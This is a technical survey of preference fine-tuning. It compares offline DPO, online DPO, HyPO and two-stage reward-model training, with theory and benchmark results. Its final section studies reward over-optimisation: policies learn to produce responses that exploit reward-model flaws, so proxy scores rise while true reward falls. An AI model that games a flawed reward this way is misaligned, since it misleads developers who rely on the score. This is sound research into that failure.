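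One test of the KL penalty's role is HyPO, a method that trains on a fixed dataset with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. Nobody labels or scores these samples, so any gain over DPO must come from the penalty. On summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. It also lowered the KL divergence from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval score was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. HyPO's summarisation win rates were still lower than those reported for PPO, which suggests that scoring the fresh samples also helps.

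### Why offline training works at all

DPO works even though the condition it needs in theory is impossible to meet, seemingly because networks generalise from the responses in the data to similar ones. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reference policy that finds all three equally likely. Suppose the data contain only the first two responses, and people prefer the second. DPO then raises the weight on the second feature and lowers the weight on the first. If each weight moves by 2, the three probabilities become about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The policy has correctly moved to the third response, which was not in the data, and the probability of the preferred response has fallen from 0.33 to 0.12. The probabilities of winning responses often fall during DPO, and this generalisation is a possible harmless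 reason.

Two theoretical papers from 2025, one by Kim, Bai and colleagues and the other by Pan, Cai and colleagues (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*), prove that if each response is treated separately, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Under that assumption, a good response missing from the dataset would never become more likely. A real network, however, uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on one can change the probability of others. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a language model on a single pair, the probabilities of most other responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely. With many pairs, these side effects added up, and many preferred responses became less likely.

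Offline training can improve responses that are missing from the data only by generalising from those that are present, and it may generalise wrongly. Sampling the missing responses and labelling them shows more directly whether they are good.

### How each round improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how much this can help. They studied iterative DPO with a labeller whose choices follow people's true preferences. The policy has a simple form:

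$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)}$$

where $\phi$ lists $d$ features of a response and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. Training must find the weights $\theta^*$ of the best policy, which lie within a distance $R$ of the starting point.

A batch of response pairs is only informative about features that vary within it. If every response is equally polite, we can't learn from the labels how much people value politeness. Kim, Yun and colleagues therefore measure coverage by variance. Let $C(r)$ be the smallest number such that every policy within distance $r$ of the best one has at least $1/C(r)$ of the best policy's variance along every combination of features. $C(0) = 1$, and $C(r)$ can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$, so it is at most about 7.4 at a distance of 1 but could be about 22,000 at a distance of 5.

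If a round starts at distance $r_k$ from the target and uses $n$ pairs, the distance afterwards satisfies roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

leaving out factors for the number of features and the scale of the rewards. A closer policy has better coverage, so its next batch is more informative and brings it closer still. Once $n$ is larger than about $C(R)$, the squared distance after $K$ rounds is at most about

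$$\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2\eta^{2K}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is a number below 1. With $\eta=\tfrac12$, the second term falls by a factor of four each round, until the batch size becomes the limit.

A learner that gets all its pairs from the starting policy can't do this. Kim, Yun and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the learner's distance from the target is at least about $\sqrt{d\,C(R)/n}$, whatever algorithm it uses. The worst case is a starting policy that strongly favours one or two responses and rarely produces the others, while the best policy produces them all about equally often.

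The difference is large when high precision matters. To get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target, the offline learner needs about $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ pairs. The online learner needs about $\ln(R/\epsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ or $C(R)$ pairs, whichever is larger. If $C(R)=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the offline learner needs about 100,000 pairs, while the online learner needs about 10,000, in four rounds of 2,500. These figures ignore constants, so they support only a rough comparison.

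Both learners in this comparison get true preference labels, so the result applies most directly when people judge new responses during training. With a frozen reward model, the policy converges just as quickly, but to the preferences encoded in that model. Kim, Yun and colleagues show in a related result for policies that learn from reward scores that more rounds cannot reduce the policy's error below a level set by the reward model's error.

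Under a slightly stronger assumption about how $C(r)$ grows, the theory's best schedule uses large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. If half of each batch comes from a fixed offline distribution designed to vary every feature, two rounds are enough and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on $C(R)$. Designing that distribution requires knowing the features and solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, which would be hard to do with a real language model.

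In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proved that combining existing preference pairs with online exploration takes fewer labeled samples than using either alone, even when the existing pairs cover too narrow a range of responses for offline training to work. The existing pairs reduce the range of responses that the online stage has to search.

### How large the gain is in practice

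Kim, Yun and colleagues tested their predictions on two tasks, using frozen reward models as labellers. For summarisation, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with five rounds of online DPO and compared it with an offline policy trained for five passes over the pairs from the first round. The online policy kept improving in both reward and win rate, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The offline policy stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. The human input was the same because the reward model was frozen, but the online run used five times as many labelled pairs, so some of its advantage may come from more data rather than better coverage.

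The chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 32.0 on AlpacaEval before training. Three passes of offline DPO raised the score to 41.3, while online DPO reached 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 after one, two and three rounds. Online DPO finished about four points ahead, but offline DPO achieved more than two thirds of online DPO's improvement. Offline DPO also did slightly better on two of the six other benchmarks, ARC and TruthfulQA. The AlpacaEval gap is much smaller than the theory allows, probably because the starting model already wrote good chat responses fairly often.

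More rounds didn't always help. REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward, uses the latest policy as the reference in each round. Its score peaked at 43.8 in round three and fell to 42.9 by round five. Kim, Yun and colleagues had predicted a decline because each round multiplies each response's probability by the same exponential of the reward. After enough rounds, the policy would produce only the highest-reward response. A version that corrects for the reward already applied in earlier rounds was still improving in round five, when it scored 44.1.

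### Where the best responses lie

The benefit of fresh samples should depend on how far the policy has to move. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by changing where the reward peaks. They varied freshness by changing how many responses the policy wrote at a time, since larger batches meant that it trained on older samples.

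They began with a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. Older samples slowed learning badly when the reward peaked at responses that the reference policy rarely wrote, but did much less harm when it peaked near that policy's most common responses. Since the reward had no errors, the difference came only from how quickly the policy could reach the best responses.

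The next experiments used language models and a reward model trained on preference pairs, with response length as the true reward.

| Task | Best responses | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible, rare under the reference policy | Similar to the reference policy's responses | Higher true reward, in fewer updates |
| Skew Length | As short as possible, rare under the reference policy | 95% cut short, 5% ordinary responses | Higher true reward, with a wider gap in the reward model's score |
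| Mode Length | Close to the average length, common under the reference policy | Similar to the reference policy's responses | Little difference |

Two other algorithms showed the same pattern, although runs with the freshest samples on Mode Length were sometimes unstable. Fresh samples also gave a higher reward on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic set of instructions where a stronger reward model was used in place of human judgments. The best responses there, too, are probably unlike those the reference policy usually writes, because labellers tend to prefer longer answers.

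These experiments compare fresher with staler samples, so they don't measure the full gap between online and offline training. Length is also an easy reward to extrapolate. A reward model that has learned "shorter is better" will be right about responses much shorter than any in its data, but a reward model for a quality such as helpfulness is less likely to be right so far outside its data. The samples also didn't have to be completely fresh. On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, which matches the later finding that a slightly outdated generator is good enough.

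### Better winners matter more than fresh losers

Sampling from the policy can supply the winning response, the losing response or both. Pan and colleagues found that the winner's quality matters far more. They used a reward model to sort the responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into five levels of quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of these responses. With the worst response as the loser, improving the winner from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response as the winner, replacing the worst loser with a high-quality one only lowered the score from 36.5 to 33.6.

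They also analysed a kind of online DPO in which the winners are fixed, high-quality responses and the current policy writes the losers. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. When $\beta$ is small, both pushes have a weight of about one half in every pair. But the losers are samples from the policy itself, and pushing down on a policy's own samples has no effect on average, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. What remains is the push towards the winners:

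$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term is the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the winners, and the second is a weak KL penalty. The method is online, but it does almost the same thing as imitating a fixed dataset. It scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval with UltraFeedback prompts, against 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same winners. With Open Assistant 2 prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Ordinary offline DPO with the best and worst responses scored 36.5 and 20.9 on the two prompt sets, respectively, so sampling new losers brought no consistent gain.

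This result doesn't extend to online DPO in general. When the policy writes both responses, the winners improve as the policy does and can eventually be better than anything in the original data. The result also doesn't mean that DPO always amounts to imitation. In the Olmo 3 experiments, where the losers came from a small outside model and the pushes did not cancel, DPO worked and imitating the winners didn't.

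A small share of rejected responses sampled from the current policy can still help when the chosen responses are good. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the policy, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Replacing 20% brought no further gain. It is unclear why such a small share helped so much, since their own analysis suggests that rejected responses from the policy should contribute little.

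Kim, Bai and colleagues tried to get better preferred responses from the policy itself by drawing several responses, taking the one with the highest reward, and comparing it with another random sample. In a simplified model where each response is a single number, this makes pairs much more informative when the policy is far from the target, but close to the target they are at most about 75% as informative as two ordinary samples, because the selected responses are so similar.

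The gains on a real model were modest. Replacing the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the starting model produced a policy that beat one trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time. After another round, with preferred responses from the improved policy, the win rate was 58.6%.

### When coverage predicts no gain

Online training gains little from coverage if the original responses already vary in the ways that matter. When $C(R)$ is small, the $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ pairs that offline training needs may be no more than the $R^2/\epsilon^2$ that online training needs. The Mode Length task is the clearest example. The gain may also be small when a developer already has excellent responses from a stronger model, if they are close enough to the policy's own for it to learn from them.

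Online training also gains little if the starting policy almost never generates the responses that training needs. The fast convergence that Kim, Yun and colleagues describe begins only once a batch has more than about $C(R)$ pairs. Smaller batches rarely contain those responses, so the next policy is no more likely to generate them. This is the main argument for adding bonuses for rare responses.

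Between these extremes, the theory predicts a gain when good responses are uncommon but still turn up in ordinary batches and are labeled accurately. Even then, coverage can't fully explain the gain, because training on shuffled online data lost most of it in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

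## Why a reward model trained on the same comparisons can still help

Labeling fresh samples with a frozen reward model adds no new human input, so it isn't obvious why this should work better than running DPO on the original pairs.

Information theory makes the problem precise. The data-processing inequality states that if A influences B, and B alone influences C, then C can't contain more information about A than B does. Here people's preferences shape the pairs, the pairs shape the reward model, and the reward model shapes the labels on new samples, so

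$$I(\text{preferences};\,\text{new labels}) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\,\text{reward model}) \;\le\; I(\text{preferences};\,\text{pairs})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The reward model does inherit a lot from pre-training, but DPO usually starts from the same pre-trained model. Fitting a reward model therefore looks like a detour that can lose information and never gain any.

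In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why training a reward model first still tends to give better policies. The inequality allows for this because it limits how much information is available, not how easily a learner can use it. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation.

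### When both routes lead to the same policy

Under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. To prove this, Swamy and colleagues treat each policy as a reward function that scores a response by the logarithm of its probability, $r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Leaving out the reference policy for now, offline training picks the policy whose scores best fit the pairs under Bradley-Terry. Two-stage training first picks the best-fitting reward function $\hat r$, and then the policy that maximises

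$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. It stands in for the KL penalty, with $\beta=1$.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the reward model can represent all the functions $r_\pi$ that the available policies define and no others, and that every optimisation reaches its exact optimum. Both routes then have the same optimal policies.

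The proof is short. Both routes begin by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so if $\hat\pi$ is the best policy offline, the best reward function is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. The second stage's objective can be rewritten as

$$\log Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r}\big), \qquad \pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

so its solution is the policy closest to $\pi_{\hat r}$. But $e^{\log\hat\pi}$ is just $\hat\pi$, so the second stage ends up where offline training already was. For example, if people prefer one of two responses 73% of the time, offline training gives it a probability of 0.73. A reward model learns a gap of 1 between them, and the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also writes the better one with probability 0.73.

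Adding a reference policy turns the offline method into DPO and requires the further assumption that the network can represent whichever of all possible policies fit the pairs best. The theorem holds no matter how few pairs there are or how poorly they cover the possible responses. When coverage is poor, many policies fit equally well, and the theorem shows that the two sets of optima are the same, but not which optimum training will find. The theorem is consistent with the online guarantee of Song and colleagues, which relies on a limit on the reward model's scores that DPO's implicit reward doesn't have.

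### A gap where the theorem predicts none

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce these conditions with real models. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human-labelled pairs. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues trained every policy with the DPO loss and the same settings, and put a lot of effort into tuning offline DPO.

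For what they call online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained policy's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives these win rates over three training seeds:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
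|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| "Online" DPO from the fine-tuned policy | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| "Online" DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same starting checkpoint and number of training steps, the reward-model route won by about six points at both model sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, the reward model also improved a policy already trained on the same pairs, by much more than a second pass of offline DPO did. To check that the gain didn't just reflect GPT-4o's judgments, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well the policies fit the human preference data, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy on that measure too.

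The policy generates all its summaries in one batch before training starts, so these runs aren't online in the usual sense, and Lanchantin and colleagues would count them as offline. Unlike in ordinary offline DPO, the responses come from the starting policy instead of the assortment of models behind the human dataset, and the reward model picks the best and worst of 25. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model can get more out of the same human labels, but not whether generating new samples during training helps further.

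### Rival explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the samples help, since their labels contain no new human judgements. They add that, given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling. But that computation would have to consider every possible continuation of every partial response, so sampling may be the only practical way to find the policy.

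Coverage is another possible explanation, since DPO can't control how likely the policy is to write responses outside its training data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains everything. The KL penalty that HyPO adds to DPO doesn't fully close the gap with online methods, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. They also point out that all their own runs used the same regulariser. This argument is weaker than it looks, because DPO's regulariser acts only on the responses in the training pairs, which differed between the runs.

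Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, found a different fault in how DPO regularises. They proved that when the reference policy is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, minimising a DPO-type loss can't improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones, because the loss regularises every prompt equally. This probably can't explain the gap, though, because the usual RLHF objective also moves a policy that was already ideal.

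Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training set by adding prompts from the fine-tuning data, but the win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger one. These small gains suggest that the reward model probably doesn't help just by supplying extra samples that make the optimisation easier, since still more samples should then have helped further. Such samples would be redundant, and the paper compares them to filling in more squares of a Sudoku that already has only one solution.

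Online DPO still improved on offline DPO when the training data was less varied, which counts against another possible explanation, that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human dataset contains summaries from many different models. Swamy and colleagues replaced it with a narrower one, in which the fine-tuned policy wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO reached 56.8 on this data, and a round of online DPO on top of it reached 65.2.

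The same experiment gives some support to the idea that on-policy samples matter. Online DPO from the fine-tuned policy reached 58.8, only 2.0 points above offline DPO, compared with 6.4 points on the human dataset. Both methods learned here from the same policy's summaries, so part of the original gap may have come from who wrote the responses. But offline DPO also had the advantage of learning directly from the labels of GPT-4o, which later judged the results, and this could also have narrowed the gap.

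The remaining possibility is that reward models generalise better than policies, which the evidence supports. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, a policy's log-probabilities and DPO's implicit reward as ways of scoring responses, after training on the same pairs. They measured the likelihood each assigned to held-out human choices, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Scorer | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
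|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy log-probabilities, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The order of the three scorers was the same when each picked the best of up to 25 new summaries, once there were enough to choose from. This shows that the ordinary reward model learned more from the same pairs, but it doesn't explain why. All three scorers had almost the same network and starting point. The ordinary reward model was ahead even on pairs like those it had trained on, so better generalisation to unusual responses can't fully explain its lead.

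### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that using a reward model works better because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a reward model needs far fewer examples to learn to check that a path reaches the exit without passing through a wall than a policy needs to learn which way to turn at every point.

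A policy's next-token probabilities depend on how good every possible continuation would be, and DPO has to learn this entirely from preference pairs. A reward model only has to score finished responses, and reinforcement learning then determines what those scores imply for each token. We can convert a policy into a reward function by taking a logarithm, but the reverse requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The equivalence theorem shows that the policy and the reward function match, but one may be easier to learn than the other.

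In the theorem, both routes also choose from equally large sets of functions, so the hypothesis needs a further assumption that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Under this assumption, reward-model training finds a simple reward function, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward function. Swamy and colleagues proved that if offline training could search only the smaller set, it would find the same policy as the two-stage method, provided the network can represent every policy in that set. However, the only obvious way to restrict the search is to fit a reward model first.

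To test whether judging summaries is simpler, they varied the size of the reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best summary from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. Using a reward model much larger than the policy didn't help, but using a larger policy did. This fits the hypothesis, but the larger reward models may also have had too little data, since they were all trained on the same pairs.

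If the hypothesis is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In the first experiment, the summaries were two words long, which leaves almost no planning to do. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them and judged the results. Supervised fine-tuning scored 6.3 and offline DPO scored 21.9. Adding online DPO after offline DPO raised the score to 23.2, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 on ordinary summaries.

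The other task made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the true reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one that the model isn't given. A reward model would need the human-written summary to judge accurately, and a policy with access to it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, following it with online DPO scored 0.352, and following it with a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

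Both results match the prediction, but they also have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model can't learn the hidden summaries, so its labels on new samples are probably poor, and poor labels would give little gain under any theory. The offline pairs in that task were also already the best and worst of 25 samples from the fine-tuned policy, and selecting pairs this way had been part of the online method's advantage.

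The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close with unlimited human data, because the policy could learn everything directly from enough comparisons. In the 2025 version, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the pairs and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that closing the gap in summarisation would take far more pairs than they had, but we can't tell from a steady gap whether it would ever close.

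### When one of the models is too weak

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same things. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when either can't represent its target. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty. Two-stage training and offline DPO both learn from comparisons of the reference policy's responses.

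| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both can represent the same reward functions |

A small example shows how each method can fail. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 12, 12 and 0. The reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta=1$. The policy being trained is too limited to set C's probability independently, so C's log-probability is always the average of A's and B's. It also can't make A more than about 55 times as likely as B, or the reverse.

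This policy can make C rare only by strongly favouring either A or B. With a perfect reward model, two-stage training does this, and might write A 87% of the time, B 2% and C 12%. The true reward minus the penalty is then 9.9, compared with 8.0 for the reference policy. DPO stays at the reference policy and writes C a third of the time, because making A more likely than C also makes B less likely than C. The pairs favour opposite changes equally, so the reference policy fits them best. Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO gets stuck at the same point, even with true preference labels and a sampler designed to bring its objective close to that of RLHF.

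If we instead put the same restriction on the reward model and leave the policy unrestricted, DPO does better. C's score must now be the average of A's and B's. People like A and B equally, so the best fit gives all three the same score and loses the information that C is bad. The second stage then has nothing to optimise and leaves the policy at the reference, with a value of 8.0. DPO fits the policy directly to the pairs, so it reaches the true optimum, where the policy produces C about three times in a million and has a value of 11.6. The data-processing inequality allows the reward model to lose information in this way, and no amount of sampling can recover it. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model may also be why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO experiments.

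When the reward model and the policy are too weak in the same way, two-stage training and offline DPO tie, as in the equivalence theorem, but online DPO can beat them both. For example, if the true rewards of A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, and the policy has the original restriction, offline DPO compromises between ranking A first and ranking B above C, and produces A about 59% of the time. As online DPO makes A more likely, B appears less often in its samples, so errors about B matter less. Online DPO ends up producing A 87% of the time, which is as often as the restriction allows.

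The labels in this last example come from people's true preferences, so online DPO receives human input that the other two methods don't. With a frozen reward model and matching restrictions, the theory predicts no gain from sampling.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the weaker model more often than the reward model, because the next-token probabilities a policy has to represent are more complicated than the reward. They cite OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. A policy with 6 billion parameters would have written much worse answers.

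They also tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public dataset about safe answers and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. It did worse than online DPO when only the reward model was weak and when both were weak, and Shi and colleagues attribute the latter result to the reward model being the weaker of the two. When neither was weak, two-stage training gained an advantage over online DPO as they scaled up the rewards. Their theory predicts this, because online DPO's objective approximates the true one less well when rewards are large. These results support the pattern in the table, but the models are small, and they chose the weaknesses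 to match the theory.

### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, two-stage training can perform better even if both models can represent their targets. Shi and colleagues proved this for a task in which a response has just two tokens and the reward is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few of the response's features.

DPO loses this sparsity. The first token's implicit reward has to include what is likely to follow:

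$$q(a) = r_1(a) + \beta\log\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid a)\,e^{\,r_2(a,b)/\beta}$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the first token $a$ and $r_2$ is the reward for the second token $b$. Suppose two first tokens have the same $r_1$, but the reference policy follows one with a good second token 90% of the time and the other only 10% of the time. If the good token is worth 1, any other is worth 0 and $\beta=0.25$, the implicit rewards differ by about 0.51. A reward model can give both first tokens the same score. DPO has to learn the difference from the pairs, and such differences can involve every feature, including those that people don't care about.

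Let $d$ be the number of features, $k$ the number that affect the reward for the first token, and $n$ the number of pairs. Leaving out constants, the mean squared errors in the reward differences are

$$\text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}$$

With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many pairs as the reward model to reach the same error. With a million pairs, the errors would be about 0.001 for DPO and 0.00007 for the reward model.

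The proof for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million pairs in this example. The reward model's rate requires an estimator that finds the best set of at most $k$ features, and there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but its guaranteed error is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or about 0.008 with a million pairs, which is worse than DPO. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theory doesn't establish an advantage over DPO in this range.

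The advantage also depends on how sparse the reward is. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that sparsity would reduce the factor of 14 to between 2 and 3.5. The proof assumes the second token's reward is known and doesn't extend to longer responses, although Shi and colleagues expect the same problem there.

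Their experiment avoids some of these limits by using ordinary training on real text. They trained GPT-2 Large both as a reward model and with DPO on the same 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. They did this once with labels for which answer was better and once with labels for which was safer. With both kinds of label, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. This agrees with the held-out likelihoods that Swamy and colleagues measured on summaries.

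### How far the two accounts agree

Shi and colleagues present their sparse task as a concrete case of what Swamy and colleagues had proposed, and the two papers agree on the main mechanism. A reward model can learn more from a limited number of pairs because its target is simpler, and the second stage then computes part of what DPO would have to learn from the pairs. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, since the reward model only makes better use of information already in the pairs.

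Swamy and colleagues attribute the ROUGE-L result to a reward that is as complicated as the policy, whereas Shi and colleagues cite it as a case where the policy is too weak and online DPO can't help. But the theorem Shi and colleagues give for that case assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that online DPO gets true preference labels. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the labels came from a learned reward model that had no access to the hidden summaries. The result fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation better, though a poor reward model is enough to explain it.

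The accounts also differ on the effect of more data. If the gap comes only from the difficulty of learning a complicated policy from few examples, it should close with more human comparisons. If the policy network is too weak to represent the optimum, the gap can remain even with unlimited data, and a larger policy should reduce it. Tang and colleagues found a smaller gap with larger policies, but in the Pythia experiments it hardly changed between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Increasing the number of human labels and the policy size separately, with the same reward model throughout, would help tell the two causes apart.

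## How reward-model error grows as the policy moves, and what retraining repairs

A reward model may learn more from a set of comparisons than DPO does, but it can still be wrong about responses unlike any in the set. Online training searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. Some score highly because people would like them, and others because the reward model overrates them.

### How sampling finds the mistakes

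Each update in online training raises the probability of responses that scored above the baseline, so later batches contain more responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicts well on the original responses may not predict well on the optimised policy's responses.

Overrating a bad response does more damage than underrating a good one, because the policy then produces the bad response more often, which gives later updates more chances to raise its probability again. When the reward model underrates a good response, the policy produces it less often and misses an improvement. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of over-optimisation to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

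Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. Ordinary responses have a probability of 0.90 under the reference policy, good ones 0.09, and exploiting ones, which take advantage of a flaw in the reward model, 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these results:

| Policy | Exploiting responses | Mean score | Mean true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
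|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 89% |
| Optimum at $\beta=1$ | 6% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 72% |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.5$ | 26% | 0.83 | 0.06 | 41% |
| Optimum at $\beta=1/3$ | 60% | 1.46 | −0.33 | 13% |

The last column shows the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses of different kinds, both generated by that row's policy. The reward model never changes, and its accuracy falls only because the policy's responses change. A test on pairs from the reference policy would give 89% every time. In real training runs, Tang and colleagues also found that their proxy model became less accurate on the policy's responses as training went on.

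Some optimisation helps because good responses start out nine times as common as exploiting ones. At $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the weight of good responses by 2.7 and that of exploiting responses by 7.4, but the good ones still gain more probability. At $\beta=1/3$, the multipliers are 20 and 403, and exploiting responses become more common than good ones. The true reward peaks at about 0.144 near $\beta=0.82$ and falls below its starting value once $\beta$ is under about 0.53. The mean score keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, so a developer who watches only the score would miss the decline in true reward.

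Training on sampled responses can take a while to start exploiting the flaw, because a group of 16 responses from the reference policy has only a 15% chance of containing one that exploits it. When such a response appears, it gets the highest score in the group and the largest upward update. Once 6% of the policy's responses exploit the flaw, about 63% of groups contain at least one.

### The curves for score and true reward

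Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in GPT-3 models at OpenAI. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, as Tang and colleagues later did. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them.

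They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

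Here $a$ sets how fast the gold reward first rises and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, with a reward of $a^2/4b$, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Its formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where the slope would be infinite.

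Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (a divergence of about 10).

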